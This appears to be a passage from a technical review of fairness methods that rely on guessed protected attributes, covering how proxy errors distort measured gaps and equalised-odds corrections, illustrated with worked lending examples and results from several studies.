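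Which errors a classifier makes can therefore matter more than how many. Awasthi and colleagues analysed the case in which the labelling errors are unrelated to the model's predictions among people with the same true group and outcome. The estimated gap is then the true gap multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1. If the groups have equal numbers of people with the positive outcome, and the classifier mislabels shares g₁ and g₂ of them,

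γ = |1 − g₁ − g₂| / (1 − (g₁ − g₂)²).

If the classifier mislabels 20% of each group, γ is 0.6 and a true gap of 20 points is estimated as 12 points. If it mislabels 40% of one group and none of the other, the total number of errors is the same, but γ rises to 0.71 and the estimate to 14.3 points. One predicted group now contains only true members, which outweighs the larger number of errors in the other. Awasthi and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of errors in this setting, the most uneven split of errors between the groups always gives the best estimate.

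Using a proxy whose errors are split unevenly between groups is good for measuring a gap but could be bad for correcting one. In a plug-in correction, if all the errors fell on one group, only members of that group would get the wrong correction map.

If the errors are unrelated to the predictions, an analyst can estimate γ from a small sample of people whose group is known and divide the measured gap by it. Awasthi and colleagues tried this on 2,883 English and German footballers, guessing nationality from names and predicting high wages from age and a skill rating. The true gap averaged 14 points. The uncorrected estimate was off by 8.3 points on average, and a correction based on 100 players with known nationality reduced this to 5.4. Ignoring the guesses and calculating the gap directly from those 100 players gave an error of 8.4 points.

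On the Adult data, where the errors were related to the predictions, the correction made the estimate worse. Awasthi and colleagues suggest collecting the true group for the people whose group the classifier is least certain about and using its guesses for everyone else. In their experiments on Adult, this method needed much less data on true groups than random sampling did to give an accurate estimate.

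### Combining several weak proxies

Zhu and colleagues tried to correct the estimated gap without knowing anyone's true group. They first proved an upper limit on the error from comparing predicted groups instead of true ones. Part of this limit grows with the dependence between labelling errors and the model's predictions. With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, that part is zero if labelling errors and predictions are independent within each true group. The error is then at most the true gap times the sum of the mislabelled shares of the two predicted groups, which agrees with the result of Lamy and colleagues for random errors. If a quarter of each predicted group is mislabelled, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 10. The error is proportional to the true gap, so the estimate is least reliable for the most unfair models.

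The proxy can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. On COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, Zhu and colleagues guessed race from surnames and compared two types of model. The gaps between predicted groups were as small as 0.02 when the true gaps exceeded 0.10. Random forests appeared fairer than decision trees, but their true gaps were larger.

One remedy uses three group classifiers. With two groups, each person gets one of eight patterns of guesses, such as A, A, B. If the classifiers err independently of each other given the true group, the frequencies of these patterns depend only on the sizes of the true groups and the classifiers' error rates. One can therefore solve for the error rates and use them to recover the true gap, as long as each classifier is better than chance.

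Zhu and colleagues tested this on seven models that predict reoffending, using three name-based classifiers with an average accuracy of 69%. The true gap between Black and other defendants was about 20 points. The table shows the range of errors across the seven models.

| Method | Error as a share of the true gap |
|---|---|
| Comparing predicted groups | 41–51% |
| Weighted estimator | 58–67% |
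| Three classifiers, one set of error rates for everyone | 11–31% |
| Three classifiers, separate error rates for each prediction | 15–45% |

The weighted estimator did worst, probably because the classifiers had only names as input. If names are related to the prediction mainly through race, this case resembles that of the lender that approves 70% of race A and 50% of race B everywhere, where weighting estimated the 20-point gap at only 3.2 points.

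The independence requirement is hard to meet because three classifiers that all use names are likely to make many of the same mistakes, as Dasanaike's three language models did. In their experiments with photographs, Zhu and colleagues created independent errors by adding noise to one classifier's guesses and simulating two more classifiers. When the noisy guesses were 58% accurate, comparing predicted groups missed 78% of the gap, while the calibration with one set of error rates was off by 9%. When they were 82% accurate, comparing predicted groups was off by 7% and the same calibration by 21%. The calibration is therefore most useful when the proxies are poor.

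The method can also improve training. When Zhu and colleagues trained the smile detector with the uncalibrated guesses, the true gap was 5.8 points. When they used the calibrated gap instead, it fell to between 1.5 and 4.5 points, depending on the image network they used to simulate the extra classifiers.

The argument for preferring weak proxies is that they reveal less about each person. If a system randomly flips 40% of its guesses, any given guess is at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely for a member of one group as for a member of the other. But the method needs three guesses, and if they are independent and equally noisy, anyone who saw all three could learn more, since the factor could reach 1.5³, or about 3.4.

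### Estimating group shares without labelling people

Knowing each group's share of the approved applicants and of the rejected applicants is enough to estimate the gap, even without a good guess about any one person's group. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) uses methods from quantification, a branch of machine learning that estimates such shares directly, and shows that the thresholded and weighted estimators are two simple quantification methods.

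A standard quantification method adjusts the count of labels for the classifier's known error rates. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of group B and wrongly labels 10% of group A as B. If it labels 24 of 100 approved applicants as B, the adjusted share of B among them is (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 20%. If it labels 66 of 100 rejected applicants as B, the adjusted share is 80%. The lender therefore approved 80 of 100 applicants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, a gap of 60 points. Comparing approval rates by unadjusted label gives a gap of about 42 points.

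The error rates come from a reference sample of people whose group is known. A company with such a sample could run its model on those people and calculate the gap directly, so quantification is most valuable when new applicants differ from the sample. Fabris and colleagues ran five sets of experiments designed around practical difficulties such as changes in the population and small samples. In all five, their methods estimated the gap more accurately than the thresholded and weighted estimators did. Two of the methods estimated the gap precisely but were poor at identifying an individual's group, which makes them harder to misuse.

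## Equalising error rates with predicted groups

A lender that adopts equalised odds must approve repayers at the same rate in every group, and likewise for defaulters. The standard correction for yes-or-no decisions is simple enough to show exactly how a wrong guess about someone's group affects it.

### The correction when the group is known

Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model alone and change some of its answers at random. The lender needs four probabilities for this, one for each combination of group and original answer. Let p₁(A) be the chance of approving a member of group A whom the model would approve, and p₀(A) the chance of approving a member whom it would reject. Group B has its own pair, p₁(B) and p₀(B). If the model approves a share t of the repayers in group A, the corrected share is

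p₁(A) × t + p₀(A) × (1 − t).

Replacing t with the model's approval rate among defaulters gives the new false positive rate. Both rates and the expected number of wrong decisions are linear in the four probabilities, so linear programming can find the probabilities that equalise the groups' rates with the fewest expected wrong decisions.

Suppose the groups are the same size and half of each would repay. The model approves 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group A, but 70% and 30% in group B. The best solution leaves group B's decisions unchanged and makes group A's worse. The lender approves 75% of the group A members the model would approve and 25% of those it would reject. Group A's true positive rate falls to 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%, and its false positive rate rises to 30%. The rates now match, but the share of wrong decisions across both groups has risen from 20% to 30%.

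The lender cannot raise group B to group A's level this way, because changing answers at random adds no information about who will repay. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the lender now bears losses from poor predictions for group B and can reduce them by collecting better data. Reliable borrowers in group A who are refused loans at random also lose out. If the model gives a score instead of a yes or no, the lender can use a different threshold for each group, though it may still have to randomise some decisions.

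To find the four probabilities, the lender needs data that record each person's group, outcome and answer from the model. It can then apply them using only the model's answer and the applicant's group.

### Replacing the group with a guess

Suppose a group classifier mislabels a random 20% of each group. The repayers it labels A are 80% members of group A and 20% members of group B, so the model approves 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of them. It approves 74% of the repayers labelled B. The measured gap is 12 points instead of the true 20, so a correction fitted on the predicted groups is too weak. Among people labelled A, this correction approves 83% of those the model would approve and 17% of those it would reject.

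The lender can use guesses when it fits the correction, when it applies it, or both.

| Fitted on | Applied by | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Gap in points | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 90.0% | 70.0% | 20.0 | 20.0% |
| True groups | True group | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 | 30.0% |
| Predicted groups | True group | 76.7% | 70.0% | 6.7 | 26.7% |
| True groups | Predicted group | 74.0% | 68.0% | 6.0 | 29.0% |
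| Predicted groups | Predicted group | 79.3% | 68.7% | 10.7 | 26.0% |

The gap in false positive rates is the same size in every row. The refitted plug-in, in the last row, equalises the rates of the predicted groups exactly but leaves more than half of the true gap. The substituted plug-in, in the row above, does better because the lender fitted it knowing the size of the true gap.

### When the gap is sure to shrink

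In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi and colleagues asked when a correction fitted on guessed groups and applied by true group can be trusted not to make things worse. They proved that neither the gap in true positive rates nor the gap in false positive rates can grow under two conditions:

- Among people with the same true group and outcome, the guessed group is independent of the model's answer.
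- For each outcome, the shares of the two groups that the classifier mislabels add up to no more than 100%, and neither share is 100%.

The second condition is easy to meet, since random guessing gives a total of exactly 100%. If the total is below 100% and there was a gap to begin with, the gap shrinks.

The proof depends on the first condition, which makes each predicted group a simple mixture of the true groups. Let w_A be the share of repayers labelled A who really belong to group B, and w_B the share of repayers labelled B who really belong to group A. The correction makes the two mixtures equal. Working back to the true groups gives

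remaining gap = original gap × [w_A(p₁(A) − p₀(A)) + w_B(p₁(B) − p₀(B))].

In the example, the remaining gap is 20 × (0.2 × 0.667 + 0.2 × 1) = 6.7 points. The differences in round brackets never exceed 1, so the remaining gap is at most the original gap times w_A + w_B, or 8 points here.

Awasthi and colleagues did not analyse the case in which the lender must also guess each new applicant's group. The same algebra covers it if the lender uses one set of guesses for both steps. Let w be w_A + w_B, and let g be the share of repayers the classifier mislabels in one true group plus the share it mislabels in the other. The remaining gap is at most the original gap times 1 − (1 − g)(1 − w). With 20% of labels wrong in each group, the limit is 64% of the original gap, or 12.8 points. Errors of this kind still cannot widen the gap, but the guaranteed reduction is much smaller than when the lender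 knows new applicants' groups.

Correcting with guessed groups can lose less accuracy than correcting with true groups. Awasthi and colleagues proved that if each combination of group and outcome makes up a quarter of the population, and group labels are wrong at random at a single rate of up to 50%, the correction fitted on guesses never makes more errors than the one fitted on true groups. Random errors in the group labels make the model look fairer than it is, so the correction changes fewer of its predictions. Awasthi and colleagues first conjectured that the result held more generally, but then found an exception they could not explain, a simulation in which mislabelling raised the error from 40% to 40.7%.

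### When the errors follow the model's answers

The independence condition is plausible for some proxies. Awasthi and colleagues suggest predicting race from surnames while predicting creditworthiness from income. The condition is much less plausible for BISG, which uses the address as well as the surname.

They show with a small example that a few classification errors can break the guarantee. Suppose the model approves 65% of repayers in group A, 60% in group B and no defaulters. The group classifier's only errors are on 15% of the group A repayers whom the model rejects, or about 5% of all repayers in that group. Counting these people in group B raises predicted group A's approval rate to 68.6% and lowers predicted group B's to 57.0%, so the gap appears to be 11.6 points instead of 5. The correction therefore rejects 17% of the group A members whom the model would approve. Group A's true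 rate falls to 54%, which puts it 6 points behind group B instead of 5 points ahead. Applying the correction by predicted group would give the same result, because the classifier mislabelled nobody whom the model approved.

In their test on the drug survey, 40% of the gender guesses were wrong and independence held approximately. In theory, with this many wrong guesses, correction leaves at most about 80% of the original gap. The table shows averages over 200 runs for three of the drugs, with gaps in percentage points.

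| Drug | True positive gap, before and after | False positive gap, before and after | Error before | Error, fitted on guesses | Error, fitted on true gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamines | 8.5 → 7.6 | 10.6 → 6.5 | 31.7% | 33.9% | 35.2% |
| Benzodiazepines | 7.4 → 6.4 | 13.2 → 10.0 | 35.1% | 36.9% | 39.0% |
| Cannabis | 9.2 → 9.1 | 5.2 → 7.3 | 21.4% | 22.7% | 25.5% |

Most gaps narrowed, though some by less than the theory predicts, and the gap for cannabis widened. Awasthi and colleagues attribute the widening to small samples, since fitting the correction on true gender also widened that gap. The survey covers only 1,885 people, and they split the data into three parts.

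They also deliberately introduced errors into the group labels of two larger datasets. When they changed labels at random, the results followed the theory. When they changed only the labels of people whose outcome the model had predicted wrongly, independence clearly failed, and in the Adult census data the gap grew sharply even at moderate rates of mislabelling. They advise against using the correction for anyone who expects the conditions to fail.

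### A limit on the worst case

A lender without true group data cannot test for independence. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022) do not assume it in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*. They ask how large the true gap in error rates could be if the labelling errors were distributed in the worst possible way.

The lender has one dataset with features and groups, and another with features and outcomes. It trains the group classifier on the first and uses it to label the people in the second. The first dataset also gives it U_A, the share of all people whom the classifier wrongly labels A, and U_B, the share it wrongly labels B. The lender does not know who the mislabelled people are, whether they would repay, or whether the model approves them.

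Let r_A be the share of all applicants who would repay and whom the classifier labels A, and let a_A be the model's approval rate among them. Define r_B and a_B in the same way. Group A's advantage is largest if everyone wrongly labelled B is a repayer whom the model approves and everyone wrongly labelled A is a repayer whom it rejects. Moving these people back to their true groups gives

largest gap = (r_A a_A + U_B)/(r_A + U_B − U_A) − (r_B a_B − U_B)/(r_B + U_A − U_B).

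The opposite assumption gives the smallest gap, which is usually negative:

smallest gap = (r_A a_A − U_A)/(r_A + U_B − U_A) − (r_B a_B + U_A)/(r_B + U_A − U_B).

The bound is whichever of the two is further from zero, and a lender can calculate it from data it has. The bound is tight because some population consistent with the data reaches it. The same formulas, with defaulters in place of repayers, give a bound on the gap in false positive rates.

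Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, with 250 repayers in each predicted group. The model approves 200 of the 250 repayers in each group, so each group's true positive rate is 80%. The group classifier puts 40 of the 1,000 applicants in the wrong group.

If 20 errors go in each direction, the worst case gives group A 220 approvals among 250 repayers and group B 180 among 250, a gap of 88% − 72% = 16 points. Suppose instead that all 40 mislabelled people are members of group B labelled A. If they are all repayers whom the model rejects, group A really has 210 repayers, of whom the model approves 200, or 95.2%. Group B has 290 repayers and also 200 approvals, or 69.0%. The gap could therefore be 26.3 points with the same number of errors and equal rates in the predicted groups.

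| Errors | Approval rate of repayers labelled A and B | Possible true gap, A minus B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in each direction | 80% and 80% | −16.0 to +16.0 | 16.0 |
| 40 wrongly labelled A | 80% and 80% | −6.6 to +26.3 | 26.3 |
| 40 wrongly labelled A | 71.7% and 80% | −16.4 to +16.4 | 16.4 |

The last row shows what Bharti and colleagues recommend. Changing the approval rates shifts the range of possible gaps but not its width, which depends only on the classifier's errors and the number of repayers in each predicted group. The worst case is therefore smallest when the range is centred on zero. They proved that equal rates in the predicted groups centre the range when the errors in the two directions balance. Otherwise, the lender has to treat the predicted groups unequally to minimise the worst case, unless both rates are 50%.

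The correction is the linear program of Hardt and colleagues with three changes. It uses predicted groups throughout, requires the range to be centred on zero instead of requiring equal rates, and requires the corrected approval rates to satisfy the assumption that the bound depends on.

The lender can check this assumption. In each predicted group, the number of wrongly labelled people must not exceed either the number of repayers the model approves or the number it rejects. The same must be true of defaulters. In the example, the model rejects 50 of the 250 repayers labelled A, so 40 wrong labels are acceptable, but they would be too many if it rejected only 30.

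Bharti and colleagues call this assumption mild because accurate group classifiers exist, but it may not be mild in lending. A good credit model rejects few repayers and approves few defaulters, which leaves little room for labelling errors. If 10% of applicants default and the defaulters are split evenly between the two predicted groups, then 50 of every 1,000 applicants are defaulters labelled A. Either the number of these approved or the number rejected must be 25 or fewer, so the assumption allows the classifier to wrongly label at most 25 people A. The most accurate name-based classifier in the comparison by Chalavadi and colleagues was wrong about 112 of every 1,000 voters.

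### What the worst case is worth

Bharti and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with a group classifier that was wrong about 4% of people. They generated 1,000 prediction models and corrected each one both by equalising the predicted groups' rates and with their own method. When the classifier's errors balanced, the two corrections gave almost the same bounds, which guaranteed true gaps of no more than about 20 points. When all the errors went in one direction, their method gave much lower bounds than equalising did, and equalising raised the bound on the false positive gap above its uncorrected level.

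Their second test used CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. One neural network predicted whether an image showed any abnormality, and another predicted the patient's sex. The sex classifier was wrong 2.3% of the time, with about twice as many errors in one direction as in the other (1.5% and 0.8%). Before correction, the researchers could guarantee only that the true positive rates for men and women differed by at most about 10 percentage points. Their method lowered that limit to 6 points, with a small loss of accuracy.

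CheXpert records each patient's sex, so Bharti and colleagues could also measure the true gap. It was smaller after simple equalising than after their own correction. They warn readers not to conclude from this that simple equalising is better, because in practice nobody could measure the true gap.

That reply is only partly convincing. The worst case assumes that every labelling error falls where it does the most damage, which Bharti and colleagues themselves call unlikely. If the 40 mislabelled people in the example are instead all repayers, and the model approves them as often as other repayers with the same label, equal rates of 80% in the predicted groups give a true gap of zero. The recommended rates of 71.7% and 80% create a true gap of 7.1 points against group A. Centring the range makes sense for a hospital or lender that must promise a regulator a maximum gap. One that wants the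 smallest expected gap may do better with equal rates, if it has reason to think the errors are close to random.

### Undoing errors at a known rate

A lender that knows how often the classifier is wrong can try to recover the true groups' rates instead of preparing for the worst. If errors are random among people with the same true group and outcome, the rates q_A and q_B of the predicted groups are mixtures of the true rates, and one can solve for the true ones:

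true rate of A = [(1 − w_B) q_A − w_A q_B] / (1 − w_A − w_B).

In the first example, this gives (0.8 × 86% − 0.2 × 74%)/0.6 = 90%, which is correct.

Lamy and colleagues use the denominator, here 0.6, to tighten the limit on the gap between predicted groups during training. Their result covers true positive rates as well as demographic parity. They also tried repairing individual labels before training, but this reduced accuracy much more than tightening the limit did. In practice the error rate is often only an estimate, so they tested the effect of getting it wrong. They changed 20% of one racial group's labels in data on 3,738 law students, then predicted whether each student would pass the bar exam. As long as the estimate was reasonably accurate, the gap stayed close to the one they got by training on the true labels.

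Mozannar and colleagues apply the same idea to Hardt and colleagues' correction. They recover the true groups' error rates, then account for the lender applying the correction by predicted group. A member of group A has an 80% chance of being treated as A and a 20% chance of being treated as B. Their linear program equalises the true groups' error rates after this mixing.

In the example, the lender would approve everyone labelled B the model approves. Among people labelled A, the lender would approve 64% of those the model approves and 36% of those the model rejects. Both true groups then have a true positive rate of 67.1%, so the gap closes completely, which did not happen with the refitted plug-in. But 32.9% of decisions are wrong, compared with 30% when the lender knows the groups.

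The error rate after closing the gap rises quickly as the group labels get worse. If 40% of labels are wrong at random, closing the gap makes 40% of decisions wrong, compared with 50% if the lender approved everyone. The solution also becomes absurd, because among people labelled A, the lender would approve 62.5% of those the model rejects but only 37.5% of those it approves.

Noisy labels also increase the need for data. Mozannar and colleagues prove a limit on the remaining gap that is proportional to C²/√n, where n is the number of people in the sample. With two groups, C is the share of correct labels divided by the difference between the shares of correct and wrong labels. With 20% of labels wrong, C is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, and the lender needs about three times as much data for the same guarantee as it would with perfect labels. With 40% wrong, C is 3 and it needs 81 times as much. They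 tested the method on the Adult data with gender as the protected attribute. Adding their correction gave a smaller gap at every level of noise, but lower accuracy, than only training a model to be fair to the noisy groups.

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, extend the approach to several protected attributes at once, such as race and sex, and to requirements on the ratio between groups' rates. They use a table H, where H_ij is the probability that the classifier labels a member of group i as j. They multiply the counts observed in each predicted group by the inverse of H's transpose to estimate the counts for the true groups, much as quantification methods adjust a count for known error rates. They then train a model to satisfy the fairness requirement on these estimates.

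A ratio requirement might be that the lowest group's approval rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. A limit on the difference can hide severe inequality when approvals are rare, since rates of 0% and 5% differ by only 5 points. In tests on Adult and COMPAS, the method usually reduced unfairness with little loss of accuracy. But inverting the table magnifies chance variation in the data, by a factor of up to 1.7 when 20% of labels are wrong in each of two groups and up to 5 when 40% are.

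If some people have stated their group, developers can avoid guessing. Mozannar and colleagues suggest training for accuracy on everyone and for fairness only on those whose group is known. This works for equalised odds even if people of one group, or people with one outcome, are less willing to state their group, as long as their other features do not affect whether they state it. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) uses this version for a comparison, on the grounds that the main method's assumptions are infeasible in its own setting. It also notes that the guarantee includes a term that Mozannar and colleagues give no way to estimate.

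### Why errors that depend on features break the inversion

All these inversions assume that a group classifier is equally likely to mislabel every member of a group, or at least every member with the same outcome, which is rarely true.

Suppose again that the classifier mislabels 20% of each group's repayers, and that the model approves 90% of repayers in group A and 70% in group B. This time, the mislabelled members of group B all have high incomes, and the model approves them all. The errors in group A are still random.

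| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| Rates of the predicted groups | 92% | 68% | 24 |
| Rates after inversion | 100% | 60% | 40 |

The inversion makes the estimate worse. Comparing the predicted groups directly overstates the gap by 4 points, and dividing by 0.6 raises the error to 20 points. Measuring the average error rates more carefully would not help, because they are already correct. A lender that relied on the result would correct for twice the real gap and could leave group A worse off than group B. Lamy and colleagues left errors that depend on features to future work. Celis and colleagues consider an inaccurate table H, but their method still assumes that each group has fixed error rates.

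### Requiring fairness for every plausible group

Robust optimisation avoids this assumption. Wang, Guo and colleagues, who proved that the total variation distance between a true group and its predicted group limits the gap, also used that distance to train models. Suppose the lender knows that the distance for group j is at most δ_j. It then requires the model to be fair to every distribution of people Q that could be the true group:

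|P_Q(approve) − P(approve)| ≤ ε for every Q within distance δ_j of predicted group j,

where ε is the gap from the overall approval rate that the lender accepts. For equalised odds, the same requirement applies separately to repayers and defaulters. Training alternates between finding the least favourable Q for the current model and improving the model against it.

The method allows errors to depend on features in any way, which again reduces accuracy. Suppose the model approves 60% of repayers in each predicted group and the distance is 0.1. The true groups' rates could then be anywhere from 50% to 70%. To guarantee that no group's rate is more than 5 points from the overall rate, the lender would have to follow the model less closely, for example by approving 75% of the applicants it favours and 25% of the others. If the model had been wrong about 20% of applicants, the lender would now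 be wrong about 35%, even though the predicted groups already had equal rates.

Celis and colleagues also object that the theoretical guarantee covers only a model that makes some decisions at random, and that it holds on average, not with high probability. They add that the guarantee relies on solving an optimisation problem that may be computationally intractable, and that the algorithm Wang and colleagues use in practice lacks the same guarantee.

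## How much accuracy and fairness are lost as the proxy gets worse

Generali Lince and colleagues used three public datasets to measure how much of the fairness gap a plug-in correction leaves, and how much accuracy it loses, when a developer cannot get everyone's true group. They compared the plug-in with the correction for known groups and with their own method, FAUST, which uses the group probability instead of a guessed label.

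### The plug-in on three datasets

The model predicted age on Adult, the US census dataset, with sex as the protected attribute. It predicted first-year grades on Law School, which covers 20,649 students, about 85% of them White. It predicted violent crime rates on Communities and Crime, which covers 1,994 communities, grouped by majority race. The uncorrected model was an ordinary linear regression, and the group classifier was a logistic regression. The researchers used the guessed groups in maps for the true groups, so the experiment tests the substituted plug-in. They repeated it on ten random splits of each dataset.

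The table gives the squared error and the Wasserstein-2 gap as multiples of the uncorrected model's. An error of 1.05 means 5% more error, and a gap of 0.37 means 37% of the original gap remains. FairReg is an earlier method for people whose group is unknown.

| Correction | Adult: error | Adult: gap | Law School: error | Law School: gap | Crime: error | Crime: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
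| Hard plug-in | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.37 | 1.73 | 0.22 |
| Soft plug-in | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.46 | 1.50 | 0.27 |
| FairReg | 1.06 | 0.23 | 1.06 | 0.39 | 1.99 | 0.20 |
| FAUST | 1.06 | 0.07 | 1.05 | 0.11 | 1.92 | 0.09 |
| True group known | 1.01 | 0.06 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 1.66 | 0.13 |

Even the correction with known groups leaves a small gap, because the maps come from a limited sample. The error on the crime data had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across splits, so small differences in that column mean little.

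On Adult, the hard plug-in removed only 15% of the gap, and the soft one widened it. Generali Lince and colleagues conclude that plug-in methods "completely fail to enforce fairness". That reasonably describes the Adult results but is too harsh for the other two datasets, where the hard plug-in removed 63% and 78% of the gap. FairReg removed about as much of the gap on those two.

The plug-in looks worse by KS distance. On Law School, the KS distance was about 0.28 before correction. The hard plug-in left 44% of that, so at some cut-off, the shares of White and non-White students scoring above it would still differ by about 12 percentage points. With FairReg or FAUST, the difference would be about 4 points. A law school that used one cut-off for scholarships would have good reason to prefer either method to the plug-in.

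### When a small loss of accuracy is a bad sign

A correction can add little error because it is efficient or because it hardly changes the predictions. On the Adult dataset, achieving full parity using known sex adds only 1% to the error, so the plug-in's error of 1.00 is not evidence that it works well.

On the Law School data, the hard plug-in added 3% to the error, as much as the correction with known race, but left a gap more than three times as large. A developer who knew each student's race could have reached about the same gap as the plug-in by moving 63% of the way to parity. By Chzhen and Schreuder's formula, this would have added a little over 1% to the error, 40% as much as full parity.

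The plug-in compares better on the crime data. It increased error by 73%, compared with 92% for FAUST, though it left a wider gap. Generali Lince and colleagues also applied each method at partial strength and found that the plug-in's trade-off on these data was worse than FairReg's. At full strength, however, the two left similar Wasserstein gaps, and FairReg increased error by 99%, though it left a clearly smaller KS distance.

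A model that predicts the same value for everyone satisfies parity automatically, so its error is also a useful baseline. On the crime data, a constant prediction has a mean squared error of 0.055, compared with 0.022 for the uncorrected model. The hard plug-in loses about half of that advantage and FAUST about 60%. On Adult, the uncorrected model is barely better than a constant, with an error of 0.016 compared with 0.0169. FAUST's error is about 0.017, so a model corrected to full parity without knowing people's sex predicts age about as badly as a constant. A developer could reasonably decide that neither the plug-in nor full parity is worth using on this task.

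The plug-in's one practical advantage is speed. It took about 0.03 seconds to fit on Adult, compared with about a minute and a half for FAUST, but few developers would accept a much wider gap to save that time.

The results tables do not include the group classifier's accuracy on each dataset, so we cannot tell from them whether the plug-in did badly on Adult because the classifier guessed wrong too often or because of which people it got wrong. Answering that requires experiments that vary the quality of the proxy.

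### From a nearly useless proxy to a nearly perfect one

Generali Lince and colleagues did this with their artificial dataset, where the outcome is 2X₁ − X₂ plus noise and only X₁ is related to the group. As γ grows, the groups' values of X₁ move apart and vary less within each group:

X₁ = ±γ + √(1 − γ²) × standard normal noise.

The best guess of someone's group is therefore the sign of X₁. This guess is right with probability Φ(γ/√(1 − γ²)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The best possible accuracy is 54% at γ = 0.1, 72% at γ = 0.5 and 98% at γ = 0.9.

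In their sweep from γ = 0.01 to γ = 1, the Wasserstein gap left by the hard plug-in had what they call a "massive spike" at moderate γ. The gap fell to the level reached with known groups only as γ approached 1, where the guess is always right.

Part of that spike has nothing to do with the proxy. The difference between the groups' average predictions before correction is 4γ, so raising γ widens the original gap as well as improving the guesses. In this dataset, one can separate the two effects with simple arithmetic. The groups' predictions have the same shape and differ only in position, so each group's map just shifts its members by half the gap. A person with the wrong label moves the same distance in the wrong direction and ends up a full gap away from the right place. If the classifier mislabels a share g₊ of one group and g₋ of the other, then

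remaining difference in averages = original difference × (g₊ + g₋).

| γ | Best possible accuracy | Difference before | After hard plug-in | After soft plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 2.0 | 1.13 | 1.48 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The remaining difference is largest near γ = 0.5, which fits the reported spike. But as a share of the original difference, it falls steadily as the guesses improve, from 92% to 56% to 4%. The plug-in never widens the difference in averages here.

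The same arithmetic explains why the soft plug-in leaves more of the gap. Among people with a 75% probability of belonging to group +, the hard version moves everyone the full distance, which is right for three-quarters of them and wrong for the rest, so the net benefit is half that of perfect labels. The soft version moves them half as far, with the same mix of right and wrong, so the net benefit drops to a quarter. Real correction maps are rarely plain shifts, but this effect is probably one reason the soft version left a wider Wasserstein gap on all three public datasets.

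FAUST has the opposite problem when γ is small. With so little information about the group, it pulls everyone's prediction towards the overall average to guarantee parity. Predicting the average for everyone would raise the squared error from 0.25 to 5.25. At γ = 0.1, the hard plug-in adds only 0.04 to the error and leaves nearly all of the gap, which was small to start with. Many developers would prefer the hard plug-in, or no correction at all, to a model whose predictions barely differ from person to person.

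The hard plug-in left 85% of the Wasserstein gap on Adult, which also looks worse when compared with the shift formula. Awasthi and colleagues guessed gender on that dataset with 82% to 85% accuracy. If the classifier of Generali Lince and colleagues was about as accurate, plain shifts would have left roughly a quarter to a half of the difference in averages, depending on how the errors were split between women and men. Either the classifier was much less accurate, or its errors fell on people for whom they did unusual damage.

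### Why accuracy can stay flat while fairness declines

For plain shifts and two groups of equal size, the formula extends to the refitted plug-in, where the developer fits the maps on the guesses too. Suppose a fraction a of the labels in each group is correct and the errors are random. The gap between the predicted groups is then only 2a − 1 times the true gap, so the correction shifts people by too little. It also shifts people with wrong labels in the wrong direction, which multiplies the benefit by 2a − 1 again. The share of the true gap that remains is 1 − (2a − 1)².

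The table compares this with the substituted version. The accuracy loss is the added squared error, as a share of the squared error that full parity would add if the groups were known.

| Correct labels | Substituted: gap left | Substituted: cost | Refitted: gap left | Refitted: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 100% | 19% | 81% |
| 90% | 20% | 100% | 36% | 64% |
| 80% | 40% | 100% | 64% | 36% |
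| 70% | 60% | 100% | 84% | 16% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The substituted plug-in always applies the full correction, so as the proxy gets worse, its accuracy loss stays the same while the fairness benefit shrinks. When the predicted labels are no more accurate than a coin toss, it loses as much accuracy as full parity would require without making the predictions any fairer. The refitted plug-in corrects less and less as the labels get worse. Its accuracy recovers only because the predictions return to their uncorrected, unfair values.

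A developer who tracks only accuracy would therefore see no problem in the substituted version and an apparent improvement in the refitted one. Fairness declines gradually in both, but the decline starts earlier in the refitted version, where more than a third of the gap remains even when 90% of the labels are correct.

### Six corrections for yes-or-no predictions

*Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* tests the effect of worse labels on six corrections for classification. Three of them change the training data:

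- Resampling adds or drops examples to balance the groups.
- Reweighting gives under-represented groups more weight.
- The disparate impact remover adjusts people's features until their distributions match across groups.

Two other methods change how the model is trained. Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second model that predicts the group from the first model's predictions, and exponentiated gradient reduction turns the fairness requirement into a series of weighted classification problems. Hardt and colleagues' threshold optimizer adjusts a trained model's decisions by group, so it is the closest of the six to the plug-in correction.

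The researchers started with the true race labels in the COMPAS reoffending dataset and the true gender labels of 30,000 credit card customers. They changed some labels at random to create 11 levels of accuracy from 0% to 100%. Their fairness measure was the lower group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the higher group's, so 1 means parity. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio above 0.8 counts as non-discriminatory.

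The accuracy of the final predictions hardly changed with the level of label error. For four of the methods, fairness improved steadily as the labels got better. For the threshold optimizer and the disparate impact remover, fairness followed a V shape, lowest in the middle and equally high when the labels were all right or all wrong. These two methods use the guessed group both to fit the correction and to apply it, so if every label is wrong, the groups have swapped names and the correction still works. The shift formula for the refitted plug-in has the same symmetry, since (2a − 1)² is the same for 10% and 90% correct labels.

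The methods that use labels only in training have no such protection. When most of the labels were wrong, these methods gave extra help to the already advantaged group, and fairness fell sharply. Few real classifiers are wrong about most of a population, though BIFSG comes close for Asian women.

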